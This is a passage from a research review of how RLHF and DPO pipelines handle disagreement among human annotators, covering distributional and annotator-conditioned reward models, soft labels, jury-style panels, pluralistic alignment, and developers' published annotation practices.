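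A model trained to predict HelpSteer2 ratings did a little better. Its average score gap was 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed, 1.22 on pairs where they split, and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators considered tied. But on the sharpest splits the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreed pairs than to the gap for tied pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also built their own distributional reward models. The main one represents each response's score as a bell curve, as Siththaranjan and colleagues' version does, but learns from the whole spread of annotators' answers. A difference between two scores of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a significant preference. Training matches the predicted share of each answer to the share of annotators who gave it. The model also accounts for an annotator's tendency to score two similar responses alike.

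A second design predicts the share of annotators who would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. It works only on HelpSteer2, which has such ratings.

In the table, accuracy is the share of individual votes a model predicted correctly. AUROC is the ROC AUC for ranking split pairs as more contested than agreed ones, where 0.5 is chance. For models that give each response a single score, a smaller gap between a pair's two scores counts as more contested.

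| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Bell curve, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Bell curve, Zhang and colleagues' loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
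| Predicted ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model on each dataset raised AUROC by about 0.16 over ordinary Bradley-Terry training, and on MultiPref it did so with no loss of accuracy. But its AUROC there was only 0.615, which means it ranked an agreed pair as more contested than a split pair 38% of the time. A developer who used it to find contested pairs would miss many and flag many uncontroversial ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with these scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would notice the difference.

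The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't fully explain the failure here, since a reward gap of 0.41 can express a 60/40 split, and training on every vote should in theory produce that gap. The 8B model apparently couldn't predict from the text which new pairs should have a small gap.

Language models acting as judges have a similar problem. In Zhang and colleagues' test on MultiPref, a judge picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When annotators split over whether to comply or refuse, the judge favoured the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A chatbot designed to refuse whenever some users would want it to may therefore get a low score for doing so consistently.

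Picking a winner also hides cases where people would accept several answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants judge three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three people. The paper illustrates this with the question of when Malaysia became independent, which can be answered with 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

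Chua and colleagues interpret the 79% as evidence that several cultural or historical perspectives coexist. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted each one independently at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same test. The figure shows that picking one winner leaves out other acceptable answers, but not that the people who accepted those answers had different perspectives.

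### Soft labels without a reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best language model gives a response's score as β ln(π/π_ref), plus a constant that is the same for every response to the request. Here π is its probability under the model in training and π_ref its probability under the reference model. The score gap between A and B is then

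h = β ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))

and if annotators prefer A, ordinary DPO minimises −ln S(h), where S(h) = 1/(1 + e^−h) is the Bradley-Terry probability. If a share q of them prefer A, the soft-label version is

loss = −q ln S(h) − (1 − q) ln S(−h)

For q = 0.6, this loss is lowest at h = 0.41, so the gap no longer grows without limit. But β matters just as much as before. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of A by 58, so a model that starts at 50% again ends at 98%. For the model to end at 60%, the developer would have to train it towards a label of about 51%.

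*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss with a different q for every pair. It converts each annotator's answer to a number, such as 0.9 for "A is clearly better" and 0.5 for a tie, and combines the numbers across annotators and criteria. On Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed rose from 79.5% with ordinary DPO to 90.0% with FGD-Align. On split pairs, FGD-Align's predicted preference was on average 8 percentage points from 50%, compared with 10 for DPO.

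The model was already 8 points from 50% before any preference training, so on split pairs the method seems mainly to have prevented overconfidence. The measure also treats 50% as the ideal for every split, including a 3–1 vote. The clearest sign of a change in the chatbot's behaviour is the variety of its replies. On prompts that had divided annotators, DPO reduced the entropy of the replies from 6.66 to 5.75, while it was 6.87 after FGD-Align. However, varied replies don't necessarily represent the annotators' different views.

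Their results also complicate Zhang and colleagues' finding, because they suggest that a model trained on majority labels can, at least in some setups, distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. On MultiPref, ordinary DPO on majority labels did this with an AUROC of 0.751, and FGD-Align raised it to 0.812. The two teams used different language models and drew different test pairs, so it is unclear why their baselines are so far apart.

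The method preserves less dissent than its use of soft labels implies. Before averaging, Pan and colleagues rank annotators by their closeness to the group's consensus and give little weight to those furthest from it. With four annotators and the paper's settings, a lone dissenter gets about 7% of the weight instead of 25%. If three people clearly prefer A and one clearly prefers B, a plain average gives q = 0.70, but this rule gives about 0.84.

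### Margins and weights

Another way to use disagreement is to demand a larger score gap when people agree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, subtract a margin m from the gap in the reward model's loss:

loss = −ln S(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The margin is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0 for an even split and 0.2 for a 60/40 split. Most preference datasets have only one vote per pair, so the ten votes used for each pair are synthetic answers sampled from a language model, Llama 3 70B. These votes measure how unsure that model is, which may differ from how much people disagree.

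They tested the method on 150 pairs of responses, for which three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 pairs whose prompts allow several correct answers, and stayed at 0.80 on the rest. This only weakly suggests that margins help, because the test used few pairs and relied on estimates instead of real votes.

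A third approach reduces the influence of contested pairs. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's method to preference pairs. The hidden true answer can be A, B or a tie, and the method drops pairs it infers to be ties. It multiplies the DPO loss for each remaining pair by a weight that rises with agreement among annotators, with reliable annotators counting more. For equally reliable annotators, the weight is about 0.51 for a 3–2 vote and 0.88 for a unanimous one.

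All of these methods treat a 3–2 vote differently from a 5–0 vote, so they can look alike. The table gives the slope of each method's loss at a score gap of 0.41, which measures how strongly the method pushes the gap upward at that point.

| Training method | 3–2 vote | 5–0 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Majority label with a margin | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Majority label weighted by agreement | 0.21 | 0.35 |
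| Soft label | 0 | 0.40 |

Only soft labels train the reward model to match the annotators' split. Margins and weights make the model learn more from unanimous pairs than from contested ones, but they still push it towards certainty that the majority is right on a contested pair.

Huang and colleagues report that their method improves chatbots. With Llama 3 8B trained on MultiPref, the length-corrected win rate against a GPT-4 model on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 38.3%, compared with 35.6% for ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, the win rate was 46.6%, compared with 43.7%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method scored about one point higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and about one point lower on Arena-Hard.

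Most of the gain came from the inferred labels. Weighting pairs without the reliability estimates gave 35.8% and 42.5%, no better overall than ordinary DPO. The method also classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under an unweighted vote, so it removed many more pairs. Some of the improvement may come from training on fewer contested pairs, although removing the pairs on which annotators felt least confident helped less.

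These benchmarks measure how often a chatbot wins, so they can't show whether it serves dissenters worse, which is the main concern with reliability weights. If Zhang and colleagues are right that verbosity contributes to 38% of MultiPref's disagreements, an annotator who consistently prefers short replies could get a low reliability score when most other annotators prefer long ones.

The scores are also a limited measure of individual annotators' reliability. Huang and colleagues found that the lowest scores in MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs, so those scores are poor measures of their judgment. HelpSteer2 has no annotator identifiers, so they used each vote's position in the list as a substitute. The "third annotator" may therefore be a different person from one pair to the next, which makes gains on that dataset weak evidence that the method finds reliable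 people.

MultiPref identifies its 227 annotators, which makes a better check possible. A developer could take the low-scoring annotators who have enough labels and measure how often they agree with one another. If they agree more with each other than with the rest of the pool, they probably share a preference that the method is treating as error.

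## Can a language model be trained on individual annotators or a chosen panel?

A reward model that gives each reply a single score can't match the preferences of both an annotator who likes short replies and one who likes long ones. A distributional reward model can represent the disagreement, but not which annotator holds which opinion. An annotator-conditioned reward model takes the annotator as an input, along with the request and the response, so it can score the same reply high for one person and low for another. A developer could then choose whose predicted scores to train the language model on, as in jury learning.

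### The parts of a jury for a chatbot

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe what this would take. Mitchell Gordon, who led the jury learning work, is one of the co-authors. A developer would need:

1. a reward model that estimates how much each annotator values a response;
2. a panel of annotators;
3. a welfare function, which is a rule for combining the panel's scores into one number;
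4. a language model trained to write responses for which that number is high.

Sorensen and colleagues treat the last step as ordinary reward maximisation, so the new work is in the first three. They propose the scheme mainly as a kind of benchmark, which they call jury-pluralistic, and recommend that real people check any simulated jury's results. That check matters more for a chatbot than for a toxicity filter, which only rates comments that other people wrote, because a chatbot in training learns to write whatever scores well, including replies that the juror model overrates.

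No developer seems to have published a language model trained against a chosen panel of individually modelled annotators, though such work could easily exist under another name. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, mentioned earlier, comes close, but its recruited jury sets the weights on a fixed collection of reward models. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) uses a "jury" of five language models that accepts an answer if at least three of them do. The jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. But at its strict setting it rejected 11 of 12 training answers about former states in one test and 10 of 12 in another, much like the single judges, so voting didn't remove their shared error.

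### What moving a seat does to a chatbot

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example that works well as a panel. People want a summary, and they come in three types:

| Type | Long summary | Medium summary | Short summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Prefers short | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Mildly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |

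Suppose a developer fills twelve seats with these types, averages their scores, and trains a chatbot that starts out equally likely to write each summary. With β (the cost of straying from the reference model) at 0.1, the formula from the last section gives these results:

| Seats (long, short, medium) | Average for long | Average for short | Average for medium | What the chatbot writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
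| 4, 4, 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 | long 49%, short 49% |
| 3, 5, 4 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.00 | short 99.7% |
| 2, 2, 8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | medium 93% |

Moving one seat makes the chatbot write short summaries almost every time, even though seven of the twelve jurors prefer medium ones. The choice of panel determines whose preferences count, but the training still rewards a single best answer. When two answers tie, the chatbot picks between them at random, regardless of who is asking.

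### Average, or protect the worst-off?

Averaging isn't the only possible rule. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a family of welfare functions, in which u₁ to uₙ are the jurors' scores:

w = ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0, this is the average score. As α rises, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the lowest score counts. With four jurors of each type, the medium summary ranks above the other two once α passes about 0.21, because no juror gives it a zero.

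But a developer can't safely apply such a rule to scores learned from comparisons. Adding 10 to all of one juror's scores changes none of that juror's predicted votes, so the developer can't tell from the data which version is right. If the developer adds 10 to the scores of every juror but one, that one juror has the lowest score whatever the chatbot writes, and the worst-off rule follows their preferences alone. An average still ranks the responses the same way, because every response's average rises by the same amount. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums have this property. They consider equal weights the natural choice and think unequal ones need a strong justification, which a developer who chooses a jury's makeup would have to supply.

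Weighted sums still depend on how widely each juror's scores are spread. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a juror who picks A over B 99% of the time has a score gap of 4.6, and one who picks it 60% of the time has a gap of 0.41. The first juror therefore has about eleven times the influence on the average, which may reflect a stronger preference or just more consistent answers.

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) encountered uneven scales while training one system for many users. They replaced each raw score with the chance that the user would prefer the response to others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1. This helped in their experiments, where each user kept a separate score. But averaging these chances over a panel would produce the panel's Borda count, the same voting rule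 that ordinary reward models follow without anyone choosing it. In the summary example with equal seats, medium would win by 50.3% to 49.8%.

Shirali and colleagues call this outcome "mediocrity promotion", since no type strongly favours the medium summary. But two of the three types prefer it to a short summary, and two prefer it to a long one, so whether the outcome is a flaw depends on how much one trusts the difference between a 4 and a 1.

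### Several answers, the user's answer, or the population's spread

No panel average, however well chosen, lets a chatbot satisfy people who want incompatible things from the same reply. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could be pluralistic:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
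- A steerable model answers from a particular perspective on request. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a case of this, with the model steered to one user's values.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Presenting several answers suits requests for advice, but it makes replies long, and someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. A poor choice can make weak positions seem as credible as strong ones. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) tested this approach on 3,132 situations, such as taking down the website 4chan, by having a language model count how many of the relevant values, such as free speech, each reply reflected. A jury could encourage such replies only if its members like them, and Sorensen and colleagues note that people's preference for assertive answers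 may work against this.

The other two kinds can be compared directly. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, reject both always giving the majority's answer and sampling answers in proportion to their popularity. They propose choosing only after finding out who the user is. How much this helps depends on what lies behind the split, as with the two pools of annotators described earlier, each of which voted 60/40:

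| Policy | Two firm camps | Everyone torn |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the majority's answer | 60% get their preference | 60% |
| Match the population's spread | 52% | 52% |
| Match the user | 100% | 60% |

Matching the spread comes last in both pools. It is mainly useful for simulating a population, for example to try out a survey, where giving everyone the majority's answer would be a mistake. Sorensen and colleagues found that chat training tends to make models worse at this. They compared models' answers to multiple-choice opinion questions with those of people in the United States, using Jensen-Shannon distance, where lower is closer. After chat training, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. The distance fell for GPT-3 on a personality test, but OpenAI's changes to the available versions make that comparison unreliable.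 These are old models, but the increase is what one would expect from training that turns a 60% preference into a near-certainty.

All three kinds also need a reference group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls for developers to specify whether they measure success against the whole population, a country or a subgroup. A chatbot could present every view common in one country and still omit most of those held in another.

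### Inferring a user from a few comparisons

A reward model that adapts to individual users needs a way to handle new users, for whom it has no trained annotator vector. Variational preference learning (VPL), a method from Poddar and colleagues, computes the vector from a few of that user's own choices.

An encoder reads several comparisons that one user has labelled and outputs a bell-curve distribution over a vector z. The reward model scores each response using the text and a z drawn from that distribution. For a new pair in which the user prefers A to B, the training loss is in outline

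loss = −ln S(r(A, z) − r(B, z)) + (divergence of z's distribution from a standard one)

where S is the Bradley-Terry function. The second term pulls the estimate towards a common starting point unless the user's choices give good reason to leave it, so this is partial pooling again. The only extra data VPL needs is a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

Poddar and colleagues had no large dataset of real users with conflicting preferences, so they simulated some. In "Pets", two users agree on the best and worst of four animals and disagree about the middle two. The other datasets use UltraFeedback, a collection of responses with scores for several qualities. Each simulated user cares about one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. These are the accuracies of reward models built on GPT-2, an early language model, with the distributional model being that of Siththaranjan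 and colleagues:

| Dataset | Ordinary reward model | Distributional reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, only pairs that divide the users | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four users | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

With Llama 2 7B and two UltraFeedback users, VPL scored 76.4% and the ordinary model 47.2%.

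The baselines had little chance of doing well on UltraFeedback because Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all users agreed. When two users always disagree, a model that doesn't know which one is choosing will be right half the time. The results still show that a few comparisons can reveal which simulated user made them. But VPL's advantage fell from 25 points to 8 when the number of users went from two to four, and real people differ in more than four ways.

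The method still works when a user's answers are somewhat inconsistent. It beat the earlier methods even when the researchers reversed a quarter of the user's answers at test time. When they reversed half, which removes all information about the user, it did no worse than an ordinary reward model. The user has to answer two to eight questions from a fixed set. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed.

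Poddar and colleagues trained a system to act on the scores only in those robot tasks. In a maze where users preferred different destinations, the ordinary reward model averaged the two preferences and the robot went to the wrong place, while the robot trained with VPL usually reached its user's destination. For language, they tested only the reward models, so it remains unknown whether a chatbot trained this way would satisfy its users.

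### Shared features, personal weights

Barreto and colleagues use a simpler representation of a person. Their reward model learns a set of features φ that everyone shares, and gives person h a list of weights:

r_h(response) = w_h · φ(response)

The features might correspond to something like length or warmth, but the model learns them from the comparisons, so nobody has to name them. When a new user arrives, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights, a small classification problem that needs only a few of the user's comparisons. According to the paper, the advantage over a reward model that ignores the user grows with the number of annotators and with how much they differ. The paper also reports that the method compares well with putting a user's past choices in a language model's prompt.

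This form makes it easy to see what a panel average does. The average of the jurors' scores is

(1/n) Σ w_h · φ = (average of the w_h) · φ

so a jury of twelve gives exactly the same scores as one imaginary person with the average weights. If six jurors like warmth and six dislike it equally, that person doesn't care about it. The jury keeps no trace of the conflict unless the developer looks at the twelve scores before averaging them.

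Barreto and colleagues also worked out how to spend a fixed budget of comparisons. With m annotators who label n pairs each, the typical gap between a model's loss on the training data and its true loss on the whole population grows with

√((within-person variance / n + between-person variance) / m)

Suppose the variance of the loss is 0.04 within people and 0.01 between them, and the developer can afford 10,000 comparisons. If 100 annotators label 100 pairs each, the standard error of the average loss is about 0.010. If 10,000 annotators label one pair each, it is about 0.002. More labels from the same 100 people would barely reduce the error, because almost all of it comes from sampling so few people.

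The bound therefore favours one comparison per person. But it concerns how well the training data represent the population, and a single comparison can hardly show which of many features someone values. A developer who wants personal weights presumably needs several comparisons from each annotator. Barreto and colleagues' formula helps to weigh these against recruiting more people. They also point out that when everybody agrees, the larger personalised model needs more data and gains nothing.

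### A small committee of reward models

Many preference datasets don't record who cast each vote. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues use only the vote split. They train several reward models and give each a weight, so that for any two responses A and B, the weighted share of models that score A higher matches the share of annotators who prefer A. They call this pairwise calibration. If annotators voted 3–2 for A, three of five equally weighted models would score A higher.

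The committee can be small. If k annotators are drawn at random and each is given a reward model that reproduces their choices, the share of those models that prefer A has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of all annotators who prefer A. This is never more than 1/(4k), so with 25 models the typical error is at most 10 percentage points, however large the population. Halpern and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, but their proof establishes only that a good committee exists. Developers still have to find one without seeing annotators' complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated committee is computationally intractable in general, even for a single request. Their practical method adds one model at a time, training each on the committee's remaining error.

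Halpern and colleagues report that their committees of reward models have a lower squared error than the best possible single reward model. The single model is easy to beat as they define it, because they count only which response it ranks higher. It therefore always predicts 0% or 100%, and its squared error on a 60/40 pair is at least 0.16. An ordinary reward model can express a 60% preference through its score gap, but training a chatbot on it can turn the 60% into 98%. Halpern and colleagues would instead train a separate language model on each member of a committee of five, so that three write response A and two write response B.

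A developer can use these language models for any of the three kinds of pluralism: show the user all their answers (or a summary), pick the one that suits the user, or draw one at random according to its weight. However, the developer must train and store several language models instead of one.

However, the committee isn't a jury, because its members don't represent known people. Like soft labels, the vote shares don't record who cast each vote, so a developer can't use them to give more seats to, for example, LGBTQ+ annotators.

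Halpern and colleagues also worry that a committee member might hold views most people would reject, and they prove that a developer can drop extreme members without losing much calibration. They count a member as extreme if its rate of disagreement with annotators exceeds β times the best single model's rate, plus a margin (this β is unrelated to the one in RLHF). The result is meaningful only for β above 2. If the best model disagrees with annotators 40% of the time, a β of 2.5 puts the threshold above 100%, which no member can exceed, so the guarantee offers little protection on the questions that divide people most.

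### Can a developer skip the reward models?

DPO needs no separate reward model, so it would be a convenient way to train a chatbot on a panel. Shirali and colleagues studied whether this is possible, where the goal is a chatbot that maximises the average score over all types of user. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that anonymous votes aren't enough to determine that average, so Shirali and colleagues' remedies use increasing amounts of information about annotators.

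The least demanding method requires only pairs of votes from the same person. A developer can use these to estimate how much people's score gaps vary and correct the DPO formula for it. The correction brings the chatbot closer to the goal but doesn't guarantee reaching it.

At the other extreme, someone from every type labels every pair. A consistent loss then exists, meaning one that leads to the right chatbot given enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose three types each prefer A with a probability of 60%. All three choose A 21.6% of the time and B 6.4% of the time, so the odds that a unanimous vote favors A are 3.375 to 1. The natural logarithm of 3.375 is 1.22, and dividing by three gives 0.41, the average score gap. This also works when the types have different gaps, because their odds multiply.

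In this example, the loss discards 72% of the labelled pairs. With twelve types instead of three, it would discard 99.8%. Shirali and colleagues looked for a consistent loss that also uses the contested pairs, and proved that none exists when there are more than three types and votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Roughly, this is because how often the types split depends on how far apart they are, while a DPO-style loss uses only the chatbot's own probabilities, which reflect the average of the types. A developer who trains directly must give up either the guarantee of consistency or the data on disagreement.

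They tested the unanimous-pairs loss by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on chatbot responses relabelled by three simulated annotator types, which preferred long, short and mid-length responses respectively. The fine-tuned model's implied ranking of responses agreed with the true average score on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. But the researchers redrew the three votes on each pair until all three matched, so the comparison doesn't account for the discarded labels.

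For practical use, they suggest going back to reward models. A developer trains one for each type, averages their scores, uses the average to relabel a preference dataset, and runs ordinary DPO on the new labels. This method uses all the data and is consistent if the reward models are accurate. It would also be a fairly simple way to train a chatbot on a jury, since the developer would only have to weight each type's score by its share of the panel's seats instead of equally.

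### Five treatments of the same ratings

Most of these experiments use simulated people, but Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. Each person rated five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on 5-point scales, including one for toxicity. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and their ratings differed in roughly 85% of cases.

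Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models with DPO on five versions of the toxicity ratings. The middle column shows what each version would keep if three people had rated a response 2, 2 and 5, in that order.

| Treatment of disagreement | What remains of 2, 2, 5 | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 2, 2, 5 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded | 3 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 2 | −0.158 |
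| First person's rating | 2 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous responses only | nothing | −0.039 |

The paper concludes that disagreement carries a useful signal, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. This is hard to accept as it stands, because averaging the ratings worked about as well as keeping them all, and an average hides disagreement. An average of 3 could come from three people who agree or from ratings of 1, 3 and 5. The benefit seems to come from letting outvoted ratings affect the label, since preserving them separately added little.

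The amount of data also differs. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 ratings, about three times as many as keeping one per response. If raters differed on 85% of responses, the unanimous version would have only around 260 responses left, and this smaller amount of data, rather than the loss of perspectives, could explain its poor result.

Toxicity is the wrong measure of pluralism, because a chatbot that gave everyone the same bland answer could do very well on it. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, scored the chatbots' replies. To find out whether a treatment serves dissenters, Ali and colleagues would have had to ask the people who gave the minority ratings, or people like them, what they thought of the resulting chatbots.

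In another experiment, closer to choosing a jury, they trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046. So the choice of annotators changes how a chatbot behaves, though by much less than the choice between majority voting and averaging changed toxicity. Agreement within each group was also low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa, so a chatbot trained on women's ratings reflects an average over women who often disagreed.

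### Where the individual votes would come from

Ali and colleagues' dataset has only five ratings from each person, which would give a developer little to model individuals with. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, is more promising because it lets a developer follow one person across several judgments. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that some participants were inconsistent, and a reward model fitted to one of them would learn some of that inconsistency along with the person's preferences.

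Community Alignment, from 2025, addresses the lack of variety in the replies that annotators compare. According to Ali and colleagues' summary of the research behind it, 21 language models showed much less variety in their preferences than 15,000 people in five countries did. The researchers proposed ways of sampling more varied replies. This matters for any method in this section, because an annotator who is offered two versions of the same opinion can't express a preference for a different one, even if the dataset records who cast each vote.

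## Why did mainstream RLHF mostly not adopt these methods?

A company that trains chatbots doesn't have to wait for public data on individual annotators, because it hires its own and can record what each of them chose. Developers' papers on their early chatbots describe what they did with those choices.

### What the developers' papers describe

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, set the pattern for many later pipelines. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as annotators. They chose candidates partly for agreement with the researchers' own answers, with a soft cutoff of 75% on which texts were sensitive and which responses were better. Each annotator ranked four to nine responses to a request, and the researchers turned each ranking into pairs to train the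 reward model. Most comparisons had only one annotator's answer.

The annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. So selecting people who agreed with the researchers doesn't seem to have made them agree more with each other, although the two groups may have judged different responses.

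Anthropic took a looser approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Annotators chatted with a language model and, at each turn, picked which of two replies to continue with, so each comparison had one person's choice. The researchers didn't select annotators by agreement and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In a later check, annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. With two replies to choose from, chance agreement is about 50%, which would make kappa about 0.26. Annotators also marked how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

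Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed published documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 describes about 1.4 million comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and rated the difference on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta then trained its reward model to score the two responses further apart when the preference was stronger. These margins resemble those that Padmakumar and colleagues used, but they reflect how strongly one person preferred a response, not how many people preferred it.

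Later documents contain much less detail about annotators. Chalkidis graded the documents on ten questions and found detailed answers only in early papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and later models don't describe the annotators. The system cards for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention that data workers hired through outside platforms select preferred outputs. The documents for Claude 4 and GPT-5 don't explain how the companies used human judgments in training. Xu and colleagues summarise the survey as showing that companies virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. That is roughly right, although Meta's 2023 report still described tests for the people who wrote its example responses.

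Chalkidis surveyed models released up to August 2025 and saw no sign that a major developer had put pluralistic alignment into practice. We can be fairly confident that the RLHF pipelines of 2022 and 2023 mostly didn't use these methods. For later pipelines, the main evidence is that companies haven't mentioned such methods, and a company could use annotator models without announcing it.

Several explanations are plausible. In judging them, it helps to know whether developers gave them or commentators inferred them, and whether they already applied when the first pipelines were built. A good explanation should also account for the absence of both soft labels and annotator models.

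### One label per pair buys more pairs

Cost is the explanation that a developer has stated most directly. Ouyang and colleagues write that only one contractor labelled most comparisons "for cost reasons". They trained their reward model on about 33,000 prompts. Using five annotators per prompt would have cost about five times as much, or covered only about 6,600 prompts on the same budget.

Anthropic made a similar choice. Bai and colleagues hoped that diverse data would be about as cost-effective as a smaller, more thoroughly checked and filtered dataset. Meta reports that it chose two-way comparisons mainly to get as many different prompts as possible. As we saw with soft labels, there is a good theoretical case for spreading votes over many items, so this wasn't necessarily a mistake.

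But cost doesn't explain why mainstream RLHF mostly didn't adopt annotator models. Some of them, such as the one by Poddar and colleagues, can learn from one vote per pair as long as the developer records who cast it.

Anthropic's data would have been unusually good for modelling individual annotators. At one stage, about 20 people had supplied around 80% of it. If that share held for all 162,000 or so comparisons, those people averaged about 6,500 each, while most annotators in the jury learning dataset rated about 20 comments. The main difficulty is that Anthropic's annotators wrote their own side of each conversation, so a model might confuse what someone prefers with what that person likes to talk about. Even so, trying it would have added almost no labelling cost.

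### Whose judgment should annotators give?

A developer has little reason to preserve disagreement if it hired annotators for a prescriptive task, to apply its own standard.

OpenAI came close to stating this aim when Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also kept the team of annotators small so they could communicate closely with it, which makes sense for teaching annotators a standard but is a poor way to sample the public.

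Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators might have. They might extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. They might supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they might have authority, which means that their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the developer disagrees with it. The same 3–2 vote means something different in each case:

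| Annotators' role | What a 3–2 vote suggests | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | At least two people misjudged what the developer wants | Use the majority label or the developer's own answer |
| Give evidence about a fact | At least two people are mistaken | Use the majority label, or consult people with more expertise |
| Give evidence about a community's views | The community is probably divided | Keep the split |
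| Decide with authority | The public's representatives are divided | Apply a fair decision rule, which may be a majority vote |

Coyne places InstructGPT under the extension model, Anthropic's 2022 work under the evidence model and jury learning under the authority model. These distinctions help show that a majority label is sometimes appropriate, and that when it isn't, preserving annotators' disagreement may not fix the problem. Under the authority model, for example, a majority vote may be a legitimate way to settle a disagreement that everyone accepts is real.

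The classification fits InstructGPT only in part. The researchers' preferences are one item in a list of influences that also includes the annotators' own preferences and the requests that customers sent. For its final evaluations, OpenAI instructed annotators to decide borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which is a question about their own taste. Coyne suspects that unclear instructions of this sort partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

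Extension also works best if the developers agree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues report that researchers on an earlier OpenAI summarization project agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's annotators did. If researchers disagreed as often about chatbot responses, annotators who imitated them perfectly would still disagree.

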